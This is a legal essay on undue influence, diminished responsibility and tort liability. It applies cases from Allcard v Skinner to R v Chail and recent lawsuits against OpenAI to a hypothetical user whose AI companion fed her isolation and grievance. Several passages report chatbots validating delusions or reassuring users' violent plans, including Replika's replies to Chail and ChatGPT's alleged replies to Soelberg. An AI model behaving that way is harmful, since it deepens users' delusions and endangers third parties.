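The judges also worried about protecting givers too much. Bowen insisted that people with strong religious feelings may dispose of their property as they like and are "not the less free because they are enthusiasts". He was distinguishing the influence of a belief from the influence of a person. The two are hard to separate because people usually get their beliefs from other people, and Allen complains that neither these judges nor later ones have explained when religious influence becomes undue.

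### Why she lost anyway

Miss Allcard waited six years after leaving the sisterhood before she sued. Equity has two related defences for such cases: *laches*, which is unreasonable delay in bringing a claim, and *acquiescence*, which is accepting a state of affairs one could have challenged. Because she was free of Miss Skinner's influence after she left, Lindley and Bowen took her long silence as a decision to let the gifts stand. Cotton dissented and would have returned part of the property.

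That reasoning assumes that influence ends when the relationship does. The Spectator reported in 1887 that Miss Allcard's first Catholic director had dissuaded her from reclaiming the money, so she may have exchanged one spiritual adviser's influence for another's. The assumption is weaker still when the influence has changed someone's dispositions. Ruth might delete the app in March but believe for another year that possessions had made her miserable, so she wouldn't think to ask for her savings back. If a judge counted the delay from the day she deleted the app, he would hold that year against her even though the companion had helped cause it. Counting from when she could reconsider the gift with her own judgment would be fairer, but that date is much harder to prove.

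### The modern test

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, restated the law while deciding eight appeals. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his business. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, distinguished two kinds of undue influence. *Actual* undue influence consists of open pressure, such as unlawful threats, and the claimant has to prove it. *Presumed* undue influence arises from a relationship, and a court deals with it in four steps.

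1. The donor shows a relationship of influence. Usually this means that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, but dependence, vulnerability or domination may do instead. For some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, judges take the influence for granted and the recipient can't dispute it. *Allcard* established the same for spiritual advisers and their followers. Husband and wife are not on the list, because large gifts between them are normal.
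2. The donor shows that the gift calls for an explanation. In Lindley's formulation, it must be too large to account for by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Without this step, Lord Nicholls remarked, every child's Christmas present to a parent would be suspect.
3. If she shows both, the recipient has to produce evidence. Unless he does, the court infers that he abused his influence. The worse the gift was for the donor, the better his explanation must be.
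4. The recipient tries to show that the donor decided freely. Independent advice is the usual evidence, but it may not be enough, because a person can fully understand a gift and still be making it under someone's influence. Lord Nicholls therefore asked whether the advice had "an emancipating effect".

The following year, the England and Wales Court of Appeal applied these steps to ordinary companionship in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002). Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher who lived alone and had trouble walking, met a neighbour, Susan Osborn, outside a supermarket. She did his shopping, drank tea with him and later cooked for him. In 1999 he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. The money came to £297,005, nearly 92 percent of his liquid assets, and she never told him the total. Selling the investments exposed him to about £49,700 in tax, and he had only about £27,300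 left in cash. He died weeks later, and a cousin sued.

The trial judge believed that Pritler had meant to make the gift, and upheld it. The appeal judges set it aside because, although he wanted to give the money, he had never given the decision what an earlier judge called "full, free and informed thought".

A court can also set aside a gift that the donor made with a lawyer's advice. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* summarises a case in which the recipient lost even though the donor had his own solicitor and nobody accused the recipient of wrongdoing.

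The test is easier for claimants to meet than negligence law in one important respect. *Undue Influence* (2002), an article in a Singapore law journal, notes an English appeal ruling that a claimant need not prove she would have acted differently without the influence. Ruth would not have to show that 35 points of her readiness to give everything away came from the companion and 15 would have come anyway. Influence that only strengthened an existing wish could be enough.

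Judges still describe the basis of the doctrine in two ways. Lord Nicholls wrote of a defendant who abused his influence by putting his own interests first, whereas the judges in *Hammond* followed Cotton and said that no wrongful act is necessary. The two descriptions usually lead to the same result, but they differ when the influence comes from a company that wanted the user to talk to its AI system and was not seeking the user's savings. Such a company can argue that it abused nothing if the doctrine punishes abuse, but its intentions matter much less if the doctrine protects the donor's freedom to decide.

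### California's four factors

California's legislature has turned the same concerns into four factors that a court must consider. Under a definition in force since 2014, undue influence is excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result. A court can find undue influence without all four factors, according to Quinn and Heisler (2019) in *Undue Influence*.

*Vulnerability* includes illness, age, emotional distress, isolation and dependency. The current wording, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Welfare and Institutions Code*, also covers whether the influencer knew or should have known about the vulnerability. *Apparent authority* can come from being a relative, carer, therapist or spiritual adviser. *Tactics* include controlling whom the victim sees, using affection, and acting in haste or in secret. To assess the last factor, the *fairness of the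 result*, a court can compare the gift with what the victim received in return, her earlier intentions, and the length and nature of the relationship. FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* adds that an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence.

The table applies the factors to the two parties Ruth might accuse.

| Factor | The companion company | The commune |
|---|---|---|
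| Vulnerability | Ruth was divorced and increasingly isolated, and managers knew that heavy users lost touch with people | She was just as isolated, but the commune may not have known |
| Apparent authority | That of a trusted friend, with no claim to expertise | Perhaps that of a moral guide |
| Tactics | Affection and agreement, every evening | Unknown, though haste or secrecy would count |
| Fairness of the result | She lost her savings, but the company received none of them | It received her savings and gave nothing for them |

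The company did most of the influencing, but the commune got the money. The factors fit Miss Skinner, Mrs Osborn and most other defendants in these cases better because they both influenced the giver and received the money.

Ruth may not be able to use this statute. According to the law firm site Probate Stars, California's elder abuse law applies the definition to property taken from elders and dependent adults, and Ruth is 36. Her lawyer would have to rely on the older definition in the state's Civil Code, which the California Supreme Court applied in its best-known case on religious recruitment.

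### Molko: deception followed by persuasion

In January 1979, David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate who was unsure what to do with his life, was waiting at a bus stop in San Francisco. Two men invited him to dinner with a community of socially concerned people. When he asked whether they had a religious connection, they said no, although they belonged to the Unification Church, led by Sun Myung Moon.

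That night he agreed to visit the group's farm. Members filled his days there with exercise, lectures and discussion, and one went with him wherever he walked. He twice said he wanted to go back to the city, and each time they persuaded him to stay. On the twelfth day a member told him who they were. He was angry and confused, but he stayed for several more weeks of training. He gave the church $6,000 and joined. Months later, as he left his bar examination, deprogrammers hired by his parents abducted him. After three days with them he gave up the church.

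Molko and another former member, 19-year-old Tracy Leal, sued. The lower courts dismissed their main claims without a trial. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), a majority of the Supreme Court of California revived the claims for fraud and emotional distress and Molko's claim for his $6,000. Experts disagreed about whether brainwashing exists without physical force, and the majority held that a jury should decide whether these two recruits had been brainwashed.

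The church argued that its lie no longer mattered because both recruits knew who they were dealing with before they formally joined. The majority answered that the lie would still matter if, by then, the church had left them unable to respond independently to the truth. The church also relied on religious freedom. The majority replied that the state may not judge beliefs but may regulate conduct, and that hiding one's identity from recruits is conduct. It rejected Leal's claim of false imprisonment on the same principle, because the claim depended on her fear that her family would go to hell if she left, and threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech.

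Justice Anderson, who dissented on the revived claims, thought the record showed that both plaintiffs could still think for themselves. Molko had doubted that Moon was the Messiah and had threatened to hit a member who was following him. He had stayed because he liked the people and was looking for meaning. Anderson added that the harm came from the conversion rather than the first lie, and that no court can examine a conversion without judging a faith. His point about the evidence is serious, but it supports letting a jury hear the case, because people can doubt and quarrel even as they become less able to leave.

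A later ruling limited the reach of *Molko*. A jury awarded $32.5 million to Robin George and her mother, who claimed that the Hare Krishna movement had brainwashed Robin, and the trial judge cut this to $9.7 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, the appeal court read *Molko* as requiring proof of physical restraint for the brainwashing claim and found none. Deception therefore looks like the stronger claim for a recruit who was never physically restrained.

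The majority in *Molko* contrasted unwitting recruits with a novice who enters a monastery knowing what awaits her. Miss Allcard was such a novice, and English judges were prepared to protect her property even without any deception. Ruth falls somewhere between Miss Allcard and Molko, since she knew that the companion was software but not what the company had optimised it for or what its managers had learned about heavy users. The majority said that a non-religious organisation would face the same liability if it deceived people into undergoing coercive persuasion. Ruth's lawyer would still have to show that silence about a design goal is deception, and that sympathetic replies are coercive even though Ruth could turn them off. The ruling would help Ruth most if the company had published its figures in the twentieth month and then argued that she had carried on with full knowledge.

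### Whether a companion can hold a user's trust

Lord Nicholls described influence as something one person acquires over another. An AI companion is not a legal person, so a court would have to treat the company as the party Ruth trusted.

The company would object that she never dealt with anyone who worked there. But people trust institutions through whoever, or whatever, speaks for them. Ridge mentions an Australian case about whether a church could be liable when one of its counsellors persuaded a member of his Bible study group to guarantee his bank loan. A company's link to its AI companion is in one way closer than the church's link to its counsellor, because the counsellor had his own aims, while the company designs how its companion replies and can change it.

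It might also object that Ruth trusted the companion with her feelings, not her money. The standard case in *Etridge* involves trust in someone to manage one's finances. But in two other cases the dependence was emotional and practical before it was financial. Mrs Osborn began as a neighbour who came to tea. In *Quek v Beggs*, another Australian case that Ridge discusses, a dying woman estranged from her children depended almost entirely on her pastor and his wife for support. The court set the gifts aside, although the pastor seems to have believed sincerely that God wanted her to give him most of what she owned.

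The company's terms of service probably state that the app is for entertainment and gives no advice. Such a clause would matter to some extent, but Lord Nicholls looked at how much trust a person actually placed in the other party, not at the category of relationship. Banks, for example, do not normally have this kind of influence over their customers, but in exceptional cases they may.

A court could therefore reasonably find that the company had acquired influence over Ruth after 700 evenings of confidences. This would slightly extend the existing cases, which concern human advisers. The argument is weaker for a feed. A user may rely on a feed for news and check it out of habit, but she does not confide in it or ask it what to do, and few people would say they trust it to look after their interests.

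### Whose benefit counts

Suppose Ruth had spent the money on the app itself. A $20 monthly subscription would need no explanation, but $8,000 worth of virtual presents for the companion in one winter would, and the company would have to show that she had decided freely and with full information. The doctrine suits that claim well because the party with the influence also received the money.

Ruth's savings went to the commune, so the company has nothing to return. English courts allow a donor to recover a gift made because of a third party's undue influence, even from an innocent recipient, because the recipient paid nothing for it. Someone who gave value, such as a bank that made a loan, loses only if it had reason to suspect a problem and didn't take proper steps. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court widened the circumstances that should make a lender suspicious. Linklaters' *Supreme Court extends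 application of the Etridge Protocol* explains that a lender must now make sure a joint borrower gets independent legal advice if more than a trivial part of a non-commercial loan is for the other borrower's sole benefit. The commune lent Ruth nothing, so it can't claim a lender's protection.

Ruth would still have to prove that the company's influence was undue in relation to this gift. The companion never suggested the gift, and the company gained nothing from it. Miss Skinner gained nothing personally either, but she ran the organisation that received the money. A claim based on the company's influence is therefore weak, especially before a judge who thinks the doctrine is about abuse.

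Ruth has a better claim if she can show that the commune's own members influenced her. In *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna Consciousness*, an Australian court in 2002 undid a gift by a 36-year-old woman, pregnant with her third child, who had given a Hare Krishna community her only substantial asset, a rural property. Her reading of its scriptures had convinced her that giving up possessions would help her to grow spiritually. Nobody in the community had influence over her beforehand, and the judge found that nobody had tried to take advantage of her. But she came to trust the two representatives who negotiated the gift with her and her husband, and the judge held that this was enough to raise the presumption. He stressed that the gift was reckless and that she had no independent advice. Ridge reports that he faulted the representatives for not correcting her misreading of the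 teachings, while in Allen's account the community had told her that the gift was too large.

If Ruth spent several weeks talking to members of the commune before she paid, a judge could follow *Hartigan* and order the money returned without ruling on AI. The companion would appear in the evidence only as a reason for her isolation. If she read a website and sent the money the same night, she had no relationship with the commune and would have only the weak claim about the company's influence.

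The commune would quote Bowen on enthusiasts. But Allen counts six religious cases in the Australian state and territory supreme courts since 2000, and the donors' side won all six. That doesn't mean most such gifts are vulnerable, because few donors sue, and those with poor claims are the least likely to pay for a trial.

### What independent advice would have been

The friend Ruth dropped did warn her about the app, but not about the gift, and probably didn't know how much money Ruth had. Miss Allcard's brother was a barrister and knew more about his sister's affairs. His advice satisfied the trial judge but not the Court of Appeal.

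A lawyer who had no link to the commune and saw Ruth alone might have given her good advice. He would have needed to know how much she was giving and how much she had left, and to ask what she would live on at 60. He might have proposed that she give a tenth now and wait six months before deciding on the rest. If she had done that and then given the rest, the commune would have had strong grounds for rebutting the presumption of undue influence.

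Ruth might instead have asked another chatbot, which would have no stake in the gift and could do the calculations that nobody did for Pritler. But its advice might not free her from the companion's influence. If the second chatbot drew on a record of her new convictions, it might repeat them to her, given the effect of user profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. A court would also want to know what she had told the chatbot, because it would not be advising her on the loss of her savings if she had said only that she wanted to live more simply.

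### What undoing a gift cannot repair

The usual remedy is *rescission*, which cancels the transaction and returns each side to where it started. Courts do not normally apportion it by fault, as they can with damages for negligence, so if a judge sets aside Ruth's gift, she does not get back less because she was careless.

Rescission works best while the recipient still has the property. If Ruth gave $60,000 and the commune has since spent $40,000 on food and a new roof, with her help and approval, she may get back only the remaining $20,000. Miss Allcard's appeal concerned only two gifts of railway stock, because the money she had given had already gone to the poor.

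An order of this kind could not have compensated Miss Allcard for her years in the sisterhood, nor could it restore Ruth's friendships or pay for her injuries. Courts have been reluctant to award money for bad guidance. Ridge describes a Queensland claimant who sought compensation from a Catholic archdiocese for false theological advice and lost, because the relationship between a church and a worshipper did not by itself create the duty he alleged. Molko could ask for damages only because he also had claims for fraud and emotional distress. Martin, whom Ruth attacked, made no gift and so has no transaction to undo.

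## R v Chail and later attacks: users who harm others

A court can't undo the attack on Martin as it could a gift. A criminal court will have to decide how guilty Ruth is, and Martin may ask a civil court to make her, the companion company or both pay for his injuries. The closest criminal case is R v Chail, an English case whose defendant had also confided in an AI companion.

### Chail's three weeks with Sarai

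On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and surrendered. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, carrying an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence and then explained the sentence in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

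Chail had joined Replika, an AI companion app, on 2 December and created a companion called Sarai. Three days later he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, the chatbot replied that it didn't think so. On 17 December he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. A few days later he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right.

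The chatbot also told Chail that his purpose was to live and that it wanted to prevent his death. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told the police that he had given himself up because he remembered the remark about living, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. A lawyer could therefore cite the same three weeks of conversation both as encouragement to attack and as the reason nobody was hurt.

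### Whether the plan came first

The chatbot did not give Chail the idea. He had conceived the plan early in 2021, and he applied for police and military jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he opened the app. Hilliard was sure that Chail was not psychotic when he applied for the jobs, and thought the psychosis began in September at the earliest.

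The app may still have affected Chail's confidence, his timing and his willingness to die. He told a psychiatrist that joining Sarai, his Replika chatbot, after death was quite a big motive. Even that motive is hard to attribute to Replika, because Chail said he had heard a female voice since childhood, and he came to believe that the voice and the app were the same person. The app probably changed his wish to kill only slightly, though nobody can say what he would have done that Christmas without it.

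Three psychiatrists disagreed about how much Chail's condition excused him. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought loneliness, depression and suicidal feelings had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, agreed that the chatbot's supportive programming may have strengthened his intentions, but thought he was not psychotic and was fully responsible. Dr Hafferty thought psychosis and depression had critically impaired his judgment and self-control.

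Hilliard found that Chail was autistic and depressed, and that by Christmas he had lost touch with reality. He said Chail was deluded in believing that he was talking to an angel through the chatbot. But he held that Chail's responsibility was "still significant", because the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness" and Chail had begun preparing while he was well.

The table shows how Hilliard reached the sentence, in months.

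| Offence | Before allowing for mental disorder | After allowing for it | After credit for the guilty plea | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign | 80 | 66 | 44 | 44 |
| Offensive weapon | 42 | 35 | 23 | 16 |
| Threats to kill | 96 | 80 | 53 | 48 |
| Total | 218 | 181 | 120 | 108 |

The last column is lower for two of the offences because Hilliard wanted a proportionate total, which came to nine years. He reduced each sentence by about a sixth for mental disorder. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement, which helped Chail only as part of the evidence about his state of mind. Under a hybrid order, Chail would stay in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, until he was well enough for prison. Hilliard added five years of supervision after release.

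Ruth's case is almost the reverse of Chail's. Her hatred of Martin grew during her two years with the companion, so a judge could not point to a plan that she had made beforehand. Chail got a shorter sentence because of disorders that the judge did not attribute to the app. Ruth has no diagnosis, so unless a psychiatrist found that she was ill, she might get no reduction, even though her app helped to form her beliefs.

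### Insanity, diminished responsibility and mitigation

*Diminished capacity* here means any rule that reduces criminal responsibility or punishment because of a defendant's abnormal mental state. The main rules differ in what the defendant has to show and how much they help her.

| Rule | What the court must find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insanity | Because of a disease of the mind, she did not know what she was doing or did not know that it was wrong | Not guilty, often followed by detention in a hospital |
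| Diminished responsibility (England) | A recognised medical condition substantially impaired her understanding, judgment or self-control, and helps to explain the killing | Manslaughter instead of murder |
| Mitigation | Her condition made her less culpable | A shorter or different sentence |

English judges set out the test for insanity in 1843, after Daniel M'Naghten killed a civil servant, and California uses much the same test. The test is very narrow. Chail was psychotic, yet he told the police he had stopped because he knew what he was doing was wrong. Ruth knew that she was attacking a man and that the law forbade it, so she would almost certainly not meet the test.

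Diminished responsibility is a defence only to murder, so it could not help Chail, and it could help Ruth only if Martin had died. California once had a broader defence called diminished capacity. Legislators and voters abolished it in the early 1980s, after a jury convicted Dan White of manslaughter rather than murder for killing the mayor of San Francisco and a city supervisor. Defendants there can still use evidence of mental disorder to show that they did not actually form the intention a crime requires. Ruth did intend to attack Martin, so she can probably argue only for a lighter sentence.

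Under all three rules, judges and juries consider what the defendant could understand, decide and control when she acted, regardless of who caused her condition.

The House of Lords took this approach to an extreme in *R v Kingston* in 1994. Kingston had committed a sexual offence and said that a man who wanted to blackmail him had secretly drugged him first. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because it thought the fault lay with the man who had drugged him. The Lords restored it. They held that if Kingston had intended to do what he did, it was no defence that a drug had weakened his inhibitions, even if someone else had given it to him. Lord Mustill thought a judge could take the trickery into account at sentencing. Ruth's lawyer would have trouble overcoming this decision, since a companion's sympathetic replies are a much weaker influence than a drug.

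There are also practical reasons for the rule. Most people who commit crimes can name someone who made them worse, and a criminal trial is a poor place to judge a parent, a friend or a company that isn't on trial. But courts do consider some causes. They often refuse to excuse a defendant who brought on her own condition, for example by getting drunk. So it matters whether Ruth is to blame for her condition, though showing that the company was to blame would not help her.

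*Duress* is the main exception, because it depends on what another person did. It excuses some crimes if someone threatened the defendant with death or serious injury and she had no reasonable way to escape the threat. It covers a defendant who keeps her own values but faces a terrible choice. If the pressure makes her want what the person threatening her wants, she no longer fits the defence.

### Hearst, Malvo and Delgado's proposed defence

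Patty Hearst, a 19-year-old heiress, faced this problem. In February 1974 a small armed group called the Symbionese Liberation Army kidnapped her in Berkeley, California. Its members kept her blindfolded in closets for weeks, threatened her and lectured her on their politics, and one or more of them raped her. In April she announced that she had joined them, and soon afterwards took part in a bank robbery. She stayed with the group's remaining members until the FBI arrested her in September 1975.

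Her lawyers argued duress and called psychiatrists who had studied prisoners of war to explain how captors can break down a person's resistance. Prosecutors pointed to her chances to escape and to an incident a month after the robbery, when she was alone in a van and fired a gun to help two members get away. The shooting made more sense if her captors had converted her than if she had acted from fear, but the law had no defence of conversion. The jury found her guilty in 1976. She served less than two years of a seven-year sentence before President Carter commuted it, and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

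Lee Boyd Malvo's lawyers used similar evidence to argue insanity. In October 2002 Malvo, 17, and John Allen Muhammad, 41, shot and killed ten people in and around Washington, DC. Muhammad had taken in the boy, who had no father at home, and had isolated him, trained him and taught him that they were at war with a racist society. A defence psychiatrist diagnosed a dissociative disorder, in which a person's sense of identity breaks down, and attributed it to this indoctrination. In 2003 a Virginia jury rejected the insanity defence and convicted Malvo of murder, but chose life imprisonment over death. Muhammad was convicted separately, and Virginia executed him in 2009.

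In both cases the history of influence failed as a defence, but the eventual punishment was lighter than it might have been. The cases also show that guilt does not pass from the person influenced to the person who influenced them. Muhammad and Malvo were both held fully responsible for the murders.

In a 1978 article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, the law professor Richard Delgado proposed a defence of *coercive persuasion* for people like Hearst, whose captors had changed their outlook through isolation, exhaustion and threats. Such a person intends her crime and may carry it out calmly, so neither duress nor insanity fits. Delgado argued that she should still not be guilty, because the intention really belongs to the captors who put it there. This is close to Mele's view of Sally, who wakes up with implanted values and kills a neighbour.

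Joshua Dressler, another law professor, replied in the same journal that the argument has no natural stopping point. He asked, in effect, why an intention instilled by a violent home or a poor neighbourhood should count as a person's own if one instilled by captors does not. Delgado regarded coercive persuasion as extreme enough to treat separately. But Dressler was right about where the idea might lead, because in 1985 Delgado published an article asking whether severe deprivation in a "rotten social background" should also be a defence.

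Delgado's proposal would not help Ruth, even if a court adopted it. Nobody held her captive, and she could close the app. The proposal also requires captors who wanted the crime committed, so that a court can treat the intention as theirs. Nobody at the companion company wanted anyone to attack Martin. If the company's system turned her against him while optimising for longer conversations, the intention to hurt him was still only hers.

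### Who has blamed a chatbot since 2025

In the American cases that follow, the people who blame a chatbot are mostly suing its maker, not defending themselves against criminal charges. According to Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, Phoenix Ikner has pleaded not guilty to killing two people at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025. The claim that ChatGPT helped him comes from a victim's widow. Another suit, summarised in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him.

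A defendant who argues that a chatbot changed her takes a risk, because she has to produce the conversations to prove it, and they may also prove that she planned the crime. Chail's messages to Sarai were evidence of both his delusions and his intention to kill.

The clearest allegation of gradual change concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut in 2025. Both estates have sued OpenAI. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports the allegations. Soelberg's estate says that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him, and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. His mother's estate says that ChatGPT accepted the beginnings of every delusion and developed them into an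 imagined world that became his whole life. Its suit also describes him as already mentally unstable (Fortune, 2025). If he was, ChatGPT could still have changed him greatly, but his illness might have led to violence without it.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because his mother's estate had a similar case in a California state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether OpenAI would be liable if they were. He explained that the two deaths raise different questions, because a design that encourages delusions and self-harm doesn't necessarily encourage violence toward others, and a company might have known of one risk and not the other. For the same reason, figures showing that heavy users lose touch with their friends would be better evidence about Ruth's injuries than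 about Martin's.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed in the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026. *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* (Agraz, 2026) describes her allegation that Ikner used the chatbot for months before the attack. She says it helped him plan, and according to CyberScoop she calls the product a "substantial factor" in the harm, which is the wording of California's causation test. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention* reports an OpenAI spokesman's reply that ChatGPT had given factual answers and had not encouraged anything illegal.

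If the chatbot supplied only information, it may have made an attack easier without changing what Ikner wanted. A claim that it made the attack easier doesn't depend on his history, and it doesn't excuse him, because a man who gets help with a plan is as guilty as one who works it out alone. Soelberg's case is much closer to Ruth's, since his estate and his mother's both allege that the conversations changed what he believed about her.

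### What OpenAI had to foresee

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has argued in the FSU case that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The argument that it could not have known is harder to make in the suits over the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. Weichel's (2026) *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* reports that OpenAI admits it banned her ChatGPT account before the attack. She opened a second account.

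Families say OpenAI had flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning", as Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

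OpenAI answers that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) adds that, by the company's count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of the user's requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures support the claim that the product had working safeguards. They help OpenAI less on foreseeability, because they also mean that the system detected a problem over 1,800 times. OpenAI can reply that employees can't learn from an automatic refusal what a user is going to do.

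The company also disputes causation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), it says that Van Rootselaar complained about the newer, more cautious versions, announced that she would switch to another AI tool, and then used ChatGPT over 90 percent less. If so, the plaintiffs will have to show that earlier conversations still influenced her months later, or that a call to the police in 2025 would have prevented the attack.

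The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A student told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. People normally have no duty to control another person or warn others about them, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI can point out that a chatbot company has no clinical training, has never examined its users and has far more users than any therapist has patients.

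A duty to report every automated alert would swamp the police and expose many people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its software correctly flags 99 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one alert in a thousand would be real. But the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases say that staff had reviewed the attacker's account and wanted to report it. A duty that began only at that stage would apply to far fewer users.

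Martin would have a stronger claim if he didn't rely on the duty to warn. Ruth may never have typed a threat against him, so the company might have had nothing to report. His complaint is that the company helped create the danger by running a system that fed her grievance and cut her off from people who might have challenged it. California courts distinguish between failing to protect someone and creating the risk to him. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable, even though the station had no special relationship with anyone involved.

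The company would cite *James v. Meow Media* (2002) in response. After a 14-year-old killed three pupils at a Kentucky school, their parents sued the makers of violent video games, films and websites. A federal appeal court held that the makers could not have foreseen the boy's reaction to material that huge numbers of people used harmlessly. Ruth's companion falls between the contest and the games. It did not urge her to do anything dangerous, but it responded to her individually, and the company had her side of every conversation. The more often she had told it how much she hated Martin, the harder it would be for the company to argue that her attack was as unforeseeable as the boy's.

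The plaintiffs face other legal obstacles. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, notes that strict product liability applies to products, but courts have typically treated software as a service. Joshi argues that Section 230 does not protect what a chatbot writes. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi also argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

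In June 2026 Florida went beyond alleging negligence and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters, as NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports. Florida's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation. To be guilty of aiding a crime, a person normally has to know about it and intend to help, so carelessness about users isn't enough. Prosecutors would need evidence that someone at OpenAI knew what a particular user was planning.

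### Whether excusing the user means blaming the company

Ruth can be less morally to blame without the company being more so, because blame is not a fixed quantity. Hilliard reduced Chail's sentences because of his mental disorder, without finding that the app had caused it, so the reduction gives no reason to think worse of Replika's makers.

The company is no less to blame when the user is fully guilty. If OpenAI's leaders knew that a user was planning a massacre and unreasonably kept quiet, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege, their failure would be just as bad if she was sane. In one respect it would be worse, since a determined and clear-headed attacker is more likely to succeed.

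The same evidence can still affect both Ruth's responsibility and the company's. Suppose her logs show that the companion answered each doubt she had about her theory of Martin by reaffirming the theory, until she stopped having doubts. That would suggest that the companion's design damaged her judgment, which helps her and also hurts the company if its managers knew or should have known about the risk. Evidence that she was already ill when she installed the app would help her without necessarily hurting the company, and might help the company by suggesting that she would have attacked Martin anyway.

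The user's state of mind also affects causation. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link between the first person and the harm. On this principle, the more the companion impaired Ruth, the less her attack protects the company from liability. California's rule on superseding causes gives more weight to whether the company could have foreseen a crime of that type, so the company might still be liable even if the attack was free and deliberate.

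For damages, lowering Ruth's share does raise the company's. California juries can divide fault between a deliberate attacker and someone who carelessly made the attack possible. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a case about an assault in a bar's car park, the jury put 75 percent of the fault on the attacker, 20 percent on the bar and 5 percent on the victim.

Suppose Martin has $200,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $300,000 in pain and suffering. If a jury assigns 75 percent of the fault to Ruth and 25 percent to the company, the company owes all of the $200,000 and a quarter of the $300,000, or $275,000. If the jury instead splits the fault evenly because the companion had damaged Ruth's judgment, the company owes $350,000 for the same conduct. Jurors who understand this could be tempted to blame Ruth less so that Martin can collect more from a company that can pay.

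A user who has an excuse in criminal court may still be unable to recover her own losses from someone else. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman with schizophrenia had killed her mother during a psychotic episode and pleaded guilty to manslaughter by reason of diminished responsibility. The health trust admitted treating her negligently. The UK Supreme Court still rejected her claim for damages, including compensation for her detention, because she bore some responsibility for the killing and the civil courts should not contradict the criminal ones. Under English law, Ruth could expect the same result if she sued the company for the years she spent in prison. Martin's claim would be unaffected, because he had committed no crime.

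### What Martin is owed

Martin's claim against Ruth would survive almost any finding about her mind, including that she was ill or manipulated, because California's Civil Code makes people "of unsound mind" pay for the harm they do. If they could not have known that the act was wrong, it exempts them only from punitive damages, which a jury adds as punishment. This can seem hard on someone who is ill, but otherwise the person she injured would bear the loss.

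Martin may not get paid even if he wins against Ruth. She has given her savings away, and California law forbids insurers to cover harm that a policyholder inflicts wilfully. A finding that she was too ill to act wilfully might therefore help him recover from an insurer. A state fund for victims of violent crime could cover some of his costs without proof that the companion affected her.

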